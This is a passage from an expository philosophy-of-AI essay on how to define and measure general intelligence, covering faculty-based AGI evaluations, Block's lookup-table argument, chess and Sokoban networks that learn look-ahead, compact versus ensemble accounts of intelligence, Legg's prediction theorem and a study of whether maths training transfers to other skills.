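- *Metacognition*: knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it.
- *Executive functions*: planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks.

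The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because each needs several basic faculties at once. A person negotiating a price, for example, has to read the seller's expression, remember earlier offers and plan the next one.

This list draws on a broader range of evidence than the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Burnell and colleagues used laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, which can reveal abilities that all healthy people share. They did not count speed as a faculty, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, but they still want researchers to measure it.

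In the proposed evaluation, each AI system would do private tasks it could not have seen in training, and an independent group would check the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the system's score would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. One system might beat 95% of them at reasoning and 20% at social cognition, and its profile would show both figures.

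Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people would pass all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. If each pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be about one in eleven. A system that passed would therefore be more evenly capable than most adults.

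The DeepMind paper profiles imaginary models and contains no scores for real ones. Burnell and colleagues say that attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition still lack good tests, and that researchers have not yet established how a weakness in each faculty affects real-world performance.

### The argument against a single scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any total score would be arbitrary. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to divide them into types or decide how much each type counts. So if one reasonable model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about as plausible, will give it a very different number. A formula that penalises serious weaknesses,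 as Fourati's does, would not help, because someone still has to choose the formula.

The scores for GPT-5 illustrate their point. Three of the ten parts concern memory. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined these into one part, averaged the three scores and weighted the resulting eight parts equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 65% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 about 29% instead of 27%. Neither model's abilities would have changed. Either division is defensible, and DeepMind's list has a single faculty for memory, with working memory under executive functions.

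However, some comparisons don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten parts, so GPT-4 can't come out ahead under any choice of weights or any of Fourati's averages. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument therefore undermines the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to general intelligence, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-5 was more general than GPT-4.

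Weights also matter less when abilities are correlated, because different weightings will then rank systems in roughly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. That view fits badly with the positive correlations psychologists have found since Spearman, and language models' benchmark scores also correlate strongly. Their argument is strongest for comparisons between very different minds, such as those of a person and an octopus.

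They also warn against drawing conclusions from a single strange mistake. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. This defence works for isolated blind spots, but it applies much less to a system that can't store new memories, because that weakness limits what it can learn in every domain.

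### Does the list describe people or intelligence?

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. She later learned to read and write, graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and published a dozen books. She would have lost all 20 points for vision and hearing under the scheme in *A Definition of AGI*, and more for working-memory tasks that use pictures and sounds. A strict geometric mean of her scores would have been zero. Yet she was plainly a general intelligence. At least some items on the list therefore describe how most people get information and are not requirements for learning across many domains. Burnell and colleagues concede that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

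Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar objection using other species. They write that apes presumably have some general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and ask why apes shouldn't be the standard. A list based on apes would give more weight to climbing and none to calculus. A list based on people can also omit things that matter for machines. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes a different way of rating AI, finds that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities include no direct counterpart to working with others or controlling a body. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that social skill is spread over several parts of their list. For instance, they test under reasoning whether a system can work out what someone else knows. They exclude physical skills because they want to measure a system's mind rather than the quality of its limbs.

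A list of abilities may also commit its users to a human-like architecture, even though it seems to leave the mechanism open. Hendrycks and colleagues describe human cognition as "a complex architecture composed of many distinct abilities". They are suspicious of systems that reach the same results in other ways, and call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model might make up for its lack of long-term memory by taking in a huge amount of text at once, or use a search tool to look up facts it can't reliably recall.

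One of the storage tasks set by Hendrycks and colleagues is to summarise the ending of a novel that the user shared the day before. Suppose a system saves every conversation in a file, searches the file and writes as good a summary as a friend would. It has passed if we judge it by results. Hendrycks and colleagues object partly that these workarounds are inefficient and break down when a task involves weeks of accumulated material. That is a reasonable objection about performance, and it would no longer apply if the software improved enough. They also say that search is "not a substitute for the holistic, integrated memory" that genuine learning requires. Unless this means that the system will fail at some identifiable task, it is a requirement about architecture.

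Burnell and colleagues are more careful here, citing Marr's distinction between levels and saying that their list concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. They regard the division between short-term and long-term memory as a feature of human brains that may not apply to AI, so they would measure only how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long. They would also normally test a whole system with its built-in tools, so the file of saved conversations could earn full credit.

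Even so, parts of their list depend on how a system works. They write that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, so two systems could reach the same valid conclusions and only one of them would be reasoning. They include the ability to generate internal thoughts, although they admit that this may be impossible to evaluate. They also describe attention as critical for a system with limited resources in a complex environment, but a system with enough capacity to process everything at once might not need it.

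Both groups answer the objection that their lists copy humans. Hendrycks and colleagues say a human standard is appropriate because they are defining human-level AI. This is a good answer for comparing machines with people, but a low score then shows only that a system differs from an educated adult. The system may still be good at learning unfamiliar domains. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point. They expect that some human faculties will prove irrelevant to AI and that AI systems will develop others that people lack.

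To revise the list in this way, researchers need another sign of general intelligence to check it against. Burnell and colleagues suggest one when they call for studies of how each faculty relates to success at real tasks. If systems with poor attention learned plumbing, French and contract law as quickly as those with good attention, researchers would have a reason to drop attention from the list. They would then be judging the list by results across domains, as the optimisation account recommends.

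## Can two systems perform equally well and differ in intelligence?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems can produce the same results and differ in intelligence, and therefore that intelligence can't be judged purely by results. He imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour by looking up every reply in a list.

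### A list of every conversation

Block criticised a definition of intelligence based on Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in typed conversation. Judges are easy to fool. ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, picked out key words from what users typed. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

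Block therefore improved the definition before attacking it. In his version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that no judge happens to make. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than having more of it than someone else. His argument against this definition has five steps:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
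2. A huge team of programmers could in principle list all the conversations in which one side's remarks are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth.
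4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything, so it satisfies the definition.
5. But all it does is match strings of text, and Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". So the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block thinks the argument also works for a robot. If the robot's senses deliver information in discrete units, as a digital camera does, the robot can receive only a finite number of inputs in a given time, and programmers could list a response to each.

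Block's conclusion is weaker than the architecture account, because he rules out one way of producing behaviour without requiring any particular alternative. He imagines Martians who trade with people and enjoy their films but whose minds work very differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

### How big would the list be?

Suppose every remark is 20 words long and 10¹⁵ such remarks make sense, a figure Block calls arbitrary. The machine needs one stored reply for every series of remarks the judge could have made so far.

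| Remarks by the judge | Stored replies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | About 125,000 for every person alive |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | More than the atoms in the Earth (about 10⁵⁰) |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | More than the atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰) |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ | A conversation of about an hour |

Block's own estimate for an hour is 10¹⁵⁰⁰, because he counts whole conversations with 100 sentences each and doesn't merge the ones that begin the same way.

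Block answers the objection that no such machine could exist by arguing that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. Showing that a definition of life implies that paper clips are alive would refute the definition, even if no one had a better one. He also suggests ways to shrink the list, such as using the 850-word vocabulary of Basic English or adding some of ELIZA's tricks, but he admits that these only postpone the explosion in size.

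This is a good argument against a definition meant to cover every possible system, but it has little force against using conversation as evidence about real machines, because a machine that chats well about anything for an hour can't be using a complete list.

### Whose intelligence is it?

A second reply is that the machine's answers do show intelligence, but it belongs to the people who compiled the list. Block agrees, since if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. He compares this to a story, which he was told was true, about a man who played two chess grandmasters at once. The man copied each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he seemed to play brilliantly while contributing nothing.

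Someone could say the same of any AI, since people build all of them. Block answers that if programmers give a machine the means to learn and solve problems, the solutions it finds are its own, just as a child's ideas are her own even if her parents taught her to think.

In a footnote, however, he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to take the credit. He ultimately calls the machine unintelligent because its processing is so simple.

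### Does counting resources rescue the optimisation account?

Yudkowsky's version of the optimisation account requires efficiency, which seems to deal with the list easily. Suppose one remark in a million is a sensible reply at any point in a conversation. Six sensible replies then amount to about 120 bits of optimisation power. A person can achieve this with a brain of roughly 10¹⁵ connections, while the machine needs 10⁹⁰ stored replies, or 10⁷⁵ times as many parts.

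Whether the machine is inefficient depends on which resources count. If the list is well organised, finding a reply takes very few steps, so the machine would score as extremely efficient on a measure that counted only computation. It wastes memory and the labour of compiling the list. Yudkowsky suggested counting the earlier work of intelligent designers instead of resources, but that would not penalise a list that arose by accident, so the measure has to include memory.

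The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed to Block, along similar lines, that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly and avoids exponential growth in the resources it needs. Block replied that this concedes the argument, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also called the condition ad hoc. He thought that if a system only had to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, a compressed list might qualify, but if it had to avoid that growth altogether, people might not.

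Block is right that a supporter of an efficiency condition can't say that only inputs and outputs matter. But this concession is small, because one can measure how much memory or electricity a machine uses without knowing how it works, and a limit on memory doesn't require concepts, mental imagery or any other particular part. The condition also isn't ad hoc for Yudkowsky, who already needed it to exclude natural selection. The dilemma is less of a problem for a measure with degrees, because such a measure doesn't need a point at which a system becomes efficient enough.

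Block's other examples are harder for the optimisation account. He imagines one computer that predicts what a particular person would say by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body, and another that works out her reply from a description of her psychology. Neither needs exponentially more resources as the conversation continues, but Block thinks they arguably have no intelligence of their own. If the second computer needed no more resources than a brain, it would be as intelligent as the person it simulates, according to the optimisation account.

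That conclusion is not absurd, because the computer has to work through something that corresponds to each step in her reasoning, and the list does not. The list is a convincing example largely because it is so crude. Block describes his own case as incomplete and warns that intuitions about such examples are easy to manipulate.

### Chess with and without search

Chess programs allow a real comparison between different ways of choosing a move. Traditional engines search explicitly, considering a move, then the possible replies, then the answers to those replies. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead for both sides means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Modern engines such as Stockfish also search, but they ignore most of the unpromising lines.

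In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights to play chess without explicit search. They had Stockfish score the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave them about 15 billion examples. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. It doesn't generate the opponent's replies.

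The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs, its rating was 2299. In the researchers' own tournament, it scored about 2300, compared with about 2700 for Stockfish under a tight time limit.

The network can't be a lookup table like Block's, because it had about 57 training examples for every weight, far too many to store one by one. There are also more than 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, so most middle-game positions will be new to it. There is a similar result in Go. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner recalls that AlphaGo still played at the level of a skilled human when its developers switched off its search.

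Ruoss and colleagues' system still relied on search, though. Stockfish did an enormous amount of search beforehand to produce the training examples, which Chollet would count as part of the network's experience. The researchers also used Stockfish during some games. When several moves looked almost certain to win, the network could switch between plans without finishing any of them, so they let Stockfish choose among the network's best moves.

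Two players with the same rating may therefore behave differently. This network's only input is the current position, so it can't detect whether a move would repeat an earlier position and lead to a draw. An engine that uses search usually plays better with more time, while the network does the same calculation however much time it has. A rating averages over such differences, but examining how the systems play can reveal them.

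### Learned look-ahead

A network without a search procedure in its code may still have learned something like search. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of this in a network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that normally combines its network with search. They studied the network alone, using puzzles that a weaker network failed to solve.

Suppose the best line is a knight check, a forced capture and then checkmate by a rook on h4. The network only has to choose the knight check. The researchers replaced its internal activity for a single square with its activity from a slightly different position in which the line fails. Doing this to the square of the later move, h4 in this example, usually harmed the choice of first move much more than doing it to an ordinary square. They also trained a simple program to predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply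 from the network's activity. It was 92% accurate, counting only positions where the network clearly favoured one line.

The first result is better evidence of look-ahead than the second, because a network could contain information about a later move without using it. Interfering with the information changed the network's choice, so the network was using it. But it might have learned to recognise common combinations of two or three moves instead of searching as Deep Blue does. A player who recognises such combinations also looks ahead in a limited sense.

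Diogo Cruz extended these findings in 2025, reporting that the same Leela network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and sometimes represents more than one line of play, though this varies greatly between positions.

Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They could read from its activity where it was going to push the boxes, and they could change its route by inserting a different plan. Its plans also improved when it had extra computing steps before its first move.

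Researchers at Anthropic found a simpler kind of planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Before beginning the second line, the model activated its representation of "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

"With search" and "without search" are therefore poor descriptions of two kinds of mind. The labels describe what programmers wrote, but the network may have learned the process that matters for Block's argument.

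### The same picture from two networks

Two networks can produce practically identical output by very different means, whereas chess players differ at least slightly in their moves. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and gives its colour, and doing this for every point produces the picture.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. One of these networks draws a skull. The researchers then trained another network in the ordinary way to draw the same skull, and changed the weights in both to see the effect.

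In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made an eye wink. The network had also captured the skull's symmetry, so the two sides could change together. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort several unrelated parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it represents one regularity in several separate pieces, and *entangled*, because unrelated features depend on the same weights.

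This could matter for later learning. If one weight controls the mouth, a network that draws a skull needs only a small change to open it. In the other network, the changes that open the mouth may damage the eyes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models organised like the other network may have trouble generalising, producing new ideas and continuing to learn. This is still a hypothesis, because their evidence comes from a few pictures and very small networks. The Picbreeder networks also had an unusual history, since people had selected their ancestors through a long series of different pictures.

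If general intelligence includes the capacity to learn, then two systems can have the same skills today and differ in general intelligence. A supporter of the optimisation account can accept this, because the difference should appear in the systems' performance once they have to learn something new. Examining the systems' internal workings could help researchers predict the difference, which they would confirm by training both systems further.

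Block's machine is a special case because it would also pass a test of learning. A judge could spend half an hour teaching it a card game she had just invented and then play the game with it, and the list would contain suitable replies. If the list covers the whole test, no question the judge asks can expose the machine. It would fail only after the hour-long test ended. Block points out that people can't continue forever either, and that programmers could in principle make the list long enough to last a human lifetime.

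### Is behaviour enough evidence?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent, and their evidence is the models' behaviour. Daily Nous reports that they point out that people infer understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside one another's heads, and that no single test is decisive. They think models should be judged the same way. Johnson lists some of the evidence they accept, including gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields.

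They also argue that many supposed requirements for intelligence are unnecessary. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, so a body isn't essential. An oracle that answered every question correctly but never spoke first would also be intelligent, so a system needn't set its own goals. They say a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different.

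The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects in a comment on Daily Nous that a large enough lookup table could perform any task that involves typing. This is a fair objection to the informal definition Chen and his co-authors start from, which counts a system as generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. It also counts against their view of world models, since the table could contain correct answers to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. But they mainly argue that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, and a lookup table like Block's machine doesn't undermine evidence about systems that can exist. Maudlin answers that an unintelligent system can perform well without being larger than the universe, because language models do. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

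Maudlin has a better argument about background knowledge. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but she should be more careful if she knows that people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing that an answer came from an unaided human brain affects what we can conclude from it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a related point about IQ tests. High scores may correlate with broader abilities in people, but a language model with the same score may lack those abilities. Giving people and machines the same test is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

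A broader range of tests can partly solve this problem. Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro cite a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident, while the models remained confident. The three conclude that behaviour is not a reliable guide to the process beneath it. However, the researchers who ran the study found this difference by observing behaviour in harder cases.

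Chen and his co-authors are less convincing about learning. To critics who say that models need far more examples than children do, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but if both now take up Go, the one who learned chess in a year will probably learn it faster. A definition of general intelligence that includes the capacity to learn has to account for this difference.

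*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism. But functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, including their effects on one another, so they can agree with Block that a machine that looks up its replies in a list has no thoughts. Someone can also treat behaviour as good evidence of intelligence without accepting functionalism, just as a doctor can treat a fever as evidence of infection without thinking the two are the same.

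Vannacci says that establishing general intelligence in a machine would require showing that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. This standard is too strict, because any machine that works by physical processes would fail it once engineers fully understood those processes. A complete explanation of the brain wouldn't show that people lack intelligence either. Block's example suggests that the kind of mechanism matters. We have reason to stop crediting a machine with intelligence if we learn that it finds its replies in a list, but not if we learn that it compares the consequences of several moves.

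## Is generality one compact mechanism or many specialised ones?

A mind that works out its answers, instead of finding them in a list, might use one method for every subject or hundreds of different ones. Neither of the two main accounts of general intelligence settles which. On the optimisation account, someone who learns plumbing, French and contract law quickly is generally intelligent whether they use one learning procedure for all three or a different one for each. The architecture account requires certain parts in a certain arrangement, but the description of that arrangement could be short or very long. Yudkowsky denied that intelligence has a single essence, yet he described the mind with only five levels, each of which could contain one mechanism or thousands.

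### Compact and ensemble intelligence

The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* treats intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains and describes two ways to achieve it. General intelligence is *compact* if a single algorithm, not assembled from narrower ones, works efficiently in the domains that matter in the real world. It is an *ensemble* if it combines many narrow optimisers, each suited to one or a few domains.

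A mechanism can have a short description without being compact. AIXI takes only a few lines to define, but the essay doesn't count it as compact, presumably because it works by going through every possible environment.

The two hypotheses differ on how far an improvement in one domain transfers to others. Suppose a mind makes predictions in 100 domains with a 10% error rate in each, and an improvement halves its error rate in one of them. If its intelligence is compact, the improvement should spread and lower the average error rate to around 5%. If its intelligence is an ensemble, the average falls only to 9.95%, because the other 99 domains don't improve. According to the essay, each investment would therefore improve a compact intelligence far more, so AI would advance much faster if general intelligence were compact.

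A commenter on the essay objects that there are three possibilities, because an ensemble may or may not be able to add to itself:

| Kind of mind | In an unfamiliar domain | Effect of one improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Single process | Applies the process it always uses | Can help in every domain |
| Builder of specialists | Builds a new specialist | A better builder learns every new domain faster, while a better specialist helps in one |
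| Fixed collection | Does badly | Helps in one domain, or a few similar ones |

The essay's author replied that "ensemble" mostly meant the second kind. This matters for definitions because only the first two kinds can learn domains they weren't prepared for. The commenter also pointed out that transfer has limits even for a single process. Part of being good at chess is knowing particular arrangements of pieces, and that knowledge is useless in Go however the player acquired it.

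The essay concludes that human intelligence is an ensemble of specialised mechanisms, partly from evidence about how people recognise faces. Some people with brain damage can no longer tell faces apart but still recognise objects, and a few have the opposite problem. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay argues that a fully general mechanism for recognising faces would not narrow in this way.

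The effects of brain damage are good evidence that adult brains have specialised parts. The narrowing of face recognition is weaker evidence, because a general learner with limited capacity would also become best at recognising the faces it saw most. Both findings are consistent with a mechanism that builds specialised parts, but they don't show whether that mechanism is itself simple.

### The case for a compact core

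Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six or seven million years ago, only a few hundred thousand generations, and their brains still have much the same structures. Yet people outperform chimpanzees at sailing, metalwork, medicine and algebra, and most of these fields are too recent for natural selection to have produced a separate mechanism for each. Whatever evolved in the human line must therefore help in many domains.

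The usual explanation is that domains that look different contain the same underlying problems. A cook preparing a banquet and a builder putting up a house both have to order their work so that each part is ready in time for the next. If evolution improved the brain's ability to order steps, people would have become better at both jobs without having an instinct for either.

People can also overestimate how much a task requires general intelligence. Some expected that a machine would need it to play Go at a superhuman level, but a specialised program was enough. The argument from chimpanzees doesn't establish how many problems different domains share, so humans' advantage over chimpanzees could come from, say, thirty modest improvements, each useful in hundreds of domains.

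In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more specific case for a core. He argued that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, and that people learned language, science and engineering by applying it to different experiences. He thinks that AI researchers have not yet discovered this algorithm and that language models work differently.

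Some experiments suggest that regions of the cortex can take on each other's functions. In people born blind, the region that normally handles sight can take part in reading braille. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles.

The size of the genome is also evidence for learning over detailed inherited wiring. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about six billion bits. The brain has roughly 10¹⁵ connections, and specifying each with a single bit would take more than 150,000 times as much information. The genome can't list the connections, so it must encode rules for growth and learning.

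But the genome's six billion bits, about 750 megabytes, are enough for a large and complicated program, and nobody knows how much of the genome describes learning. Byrnes doesn't think the whole brain is simple. In earlier work he proposed that older regions beneath the cortex contain many inherited drives, such as hunger and curiosity, which steer what the cortex learns. His hypothesis is about the system that learns, and it allows the adult mind to contain many specialised parts.

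### Hanson's many tools

Robin Hanson expects intelligence to consist of many tools, none of them fully general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues that most of the value in what people learn at school, what workers learn on the job and what firms know comes from large numbers of specific tools, with relatively little from the most general ones. Innovation follows the same pattern, he says, with a few big advances and many small ones. He sees no reason for intelligence to be an exception.

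Hanson thinks academics expect intelligence to have a simple core because they admire fields such as mathematics and physics, where a few ideas seem to explain everything. They picture intelligence as whatever the mathematician John von Neumann had, and assume he was better at about five basic things rather than 100,000 small ones.

He also interprets the comparison with chimpanzees differently. He agrees that one change probably mattered most, since many unrelated advantages are unlikely to have appeared in a short time, but he thinks this change let people accumulate culture. Watching others closely, copying them, controlling one's hands and making distinct sounds each needed only a modest improvement. Once human ancestors were good enough at these, useful discoveries could build up over generations. On this view, people are good at many things mainly because others have already found the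 tools, and the human brain contains no new architecture.

Hanson's account explains how a small change in the brain could have huge effects. It isn't clearly an argument against a compact core, because culture still needs a brain able to use it, but it does show that the human brain might be only slightly better at learning than a chimpanzee's.

The argument from other kinds of innovation is also less secure than it was in 2019. Hanson then thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly because researchers would have to find so many tools. He said examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind. Language models are a possible example, since one training method has produced competence in many fields. He could answer that developers have also made thousands of smaller improvements, and that the trained models may be full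 of specific tools. But if training can find those tools automatically, a mind made of many tools doesn't have to take centuries to build.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes a form of general intelligence that need not be a single mind, which he calls "comprehensive AI services". One service might translate, another design aircraft, and a third prove theorems. The collection is general because one of its services is developing new ones.

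He pictures all possible tasks as a surface and each service as a tile that covers part of it. When a request arrives, the system represents it as a point in a mathematical space where similar tasks lie close together, and passes it to the nearest suitable service. If the request falls into a gap between tiles, a slower system trains a new service to cover it. If that fails, a broader research system that uses more resources can look for a different design or better data.

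Suppose a client wants to translate a language that no existing service covers. The system might further train a copy of the service for a related language. This takes time and computation on the first request but little on later ones, and the original service does not have to learn anything.

Drexler separates learning from competence because the two occur together in people. A person learns while she works and has to teach others what she knows, whereas a deployed AI can perform a task without learning from it, and developers can combine the experience of thousands of copies to train a replacement. He therefore thinks a collection of AI systems can be generally intelligent even if no individual system has broad competence or the ability to acquire it.

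The collection of specialised services counts as generally intelligent if judged by results, because it can learn unfamiliar domains. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires a unified mind would have to name a task the collection can't perform, such as combining knowledge from distant fields into a single plan. Drexler expects higher-level services to do this by coordinating lower-level ones.

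Drexler's proposal to build general AI from many services doesn't show that generality needs no core mechanism. Most of the generality lies in the service that develops the other services, and Drexler deliberately leaves its implementation open. It could use one learning algorithm for every service or a different one for each. He also expected translation and theorem proving to be done by largely separate systems, or at least to be easy to build that way. Developers have since built single language models that do both, so individual services have turned out broader than his examples suggest.

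### Legg's theorem

A mathematical result seems to rule out a simple and powerful general learner. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), Shane Legg considers programs that see a sequence of binary digits one at a time and predict the next. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Complexity is again the length of the shortest program, so a predictor's complexity, K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, then

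$$K(p) > n - c$$

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. To learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, a predictor must itself be about a million bits long.

For any given predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits. For example, suppose a predictor starts by guessing 0 and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence begins with 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, and the second digit is 0. The sequence continues as 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so this predictor gets every digit of a very simple pattern wrong.

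A program that generates the contrary sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take 50, the sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. The predictor therefore can't learn every sequence with a complexity of 1,050 bits or less. A longer predictor could learn this particular sequence, but it would have a contrary sequence of its own. Guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because the program can write whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability, so the predictor does no better than chance.

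The theorem applies only to predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, so it doesn't count against a short algorithm that acquires its complexity from data by storing a large amount of information about the sequences it meets. Legg shows that a simple predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. For instance, a program that looks for repeating blocks will learn a random block of a million digits once it has seen the block repeat.

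Legg also describes a predictor of fixed length that learns every sequence except those that take extremely long to compute. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts with one that matches the digits so far. Any sequence it can't learn must take at least 2ⁿ steps to reach its nth digit, for infinitely many n. For the hundredth digit that would be about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Few regularities that matter to people are likely to take that long to compute.

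This predictor is far too slow to use, though, since after only 50 digits it may need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. A learner can therefore have a short description without being efficient, and the compact hypothesis requires efficiency. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, so a fast predictor must fail on some sequence that is fast to generate. But generating that sequence requires anticipating every guess the predictor makes. A person might face something similar in a guessing game against a perfect copy of herself, but not when learning an ordinary skill such as repairing a tap.

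Legg proves that, beyond a certain complexity, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist. He puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of mathematical system and programming language. He concludes that researchers hoping to derive a powerful learner from first principles will have to rely on experiments at some point.

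### Does practice at mathematics help with anything else?

If a language model's abilities share one mechanism, training it in one subject might improve others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model that had received only its initial training. They trained copies of it on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitation, reproducing correct solutions that a larger model had written out at length. Another learned by *reinforcement*, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward whenever the final answer was right.

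They then gave the models four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (science, programming, medicine and planning) and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other reasoning without planning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 36.6 | 45.7 |
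| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 37.5 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement | 53.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both methods greatly improved the model's performance in mathematics, but only reinforcement learning raised the average score in every group of tasks. Imitation more than halved the average score on tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods when they compared more than 20 existing models.

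The planning test accounts for most of the apparent transfer to other reasoning. The original model scored only 10.7 on it, and the two trained models scored 68.6 and 65.4. Some of this gain may come from learning to answer in the required form, which models with only initial training often fail to do. Excluding the planning test, imitation added less than one point to other reasoning and reinforcement added almost ten.

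Huan and colleagues also calculate a "transferability index", the average percentage gain on other tasks divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The raw scores are a better guide, because the index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. A third copy of the model, which imitated shorter solutions, improved in mathematics only from 27.7 to about 32, but its index for other reasoning was 742%, mostly because of the planning test. The index for reinforcement was 80%.

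Reinforcement seems to have preserved the model's other skills by changing it less. When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement used 14 tokens that it ranked differently from the original model. The model trained by imitation used 158, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in a resignation email.

The damage from imitation is evidence that the model's abilities share parts. If mathematics and conversation used entirely separate weights, training on one would not affect the other. But abilities can share parts without relying on a single general mechanism, just as two unrelated programs can interfere with each other if they use the same memory.

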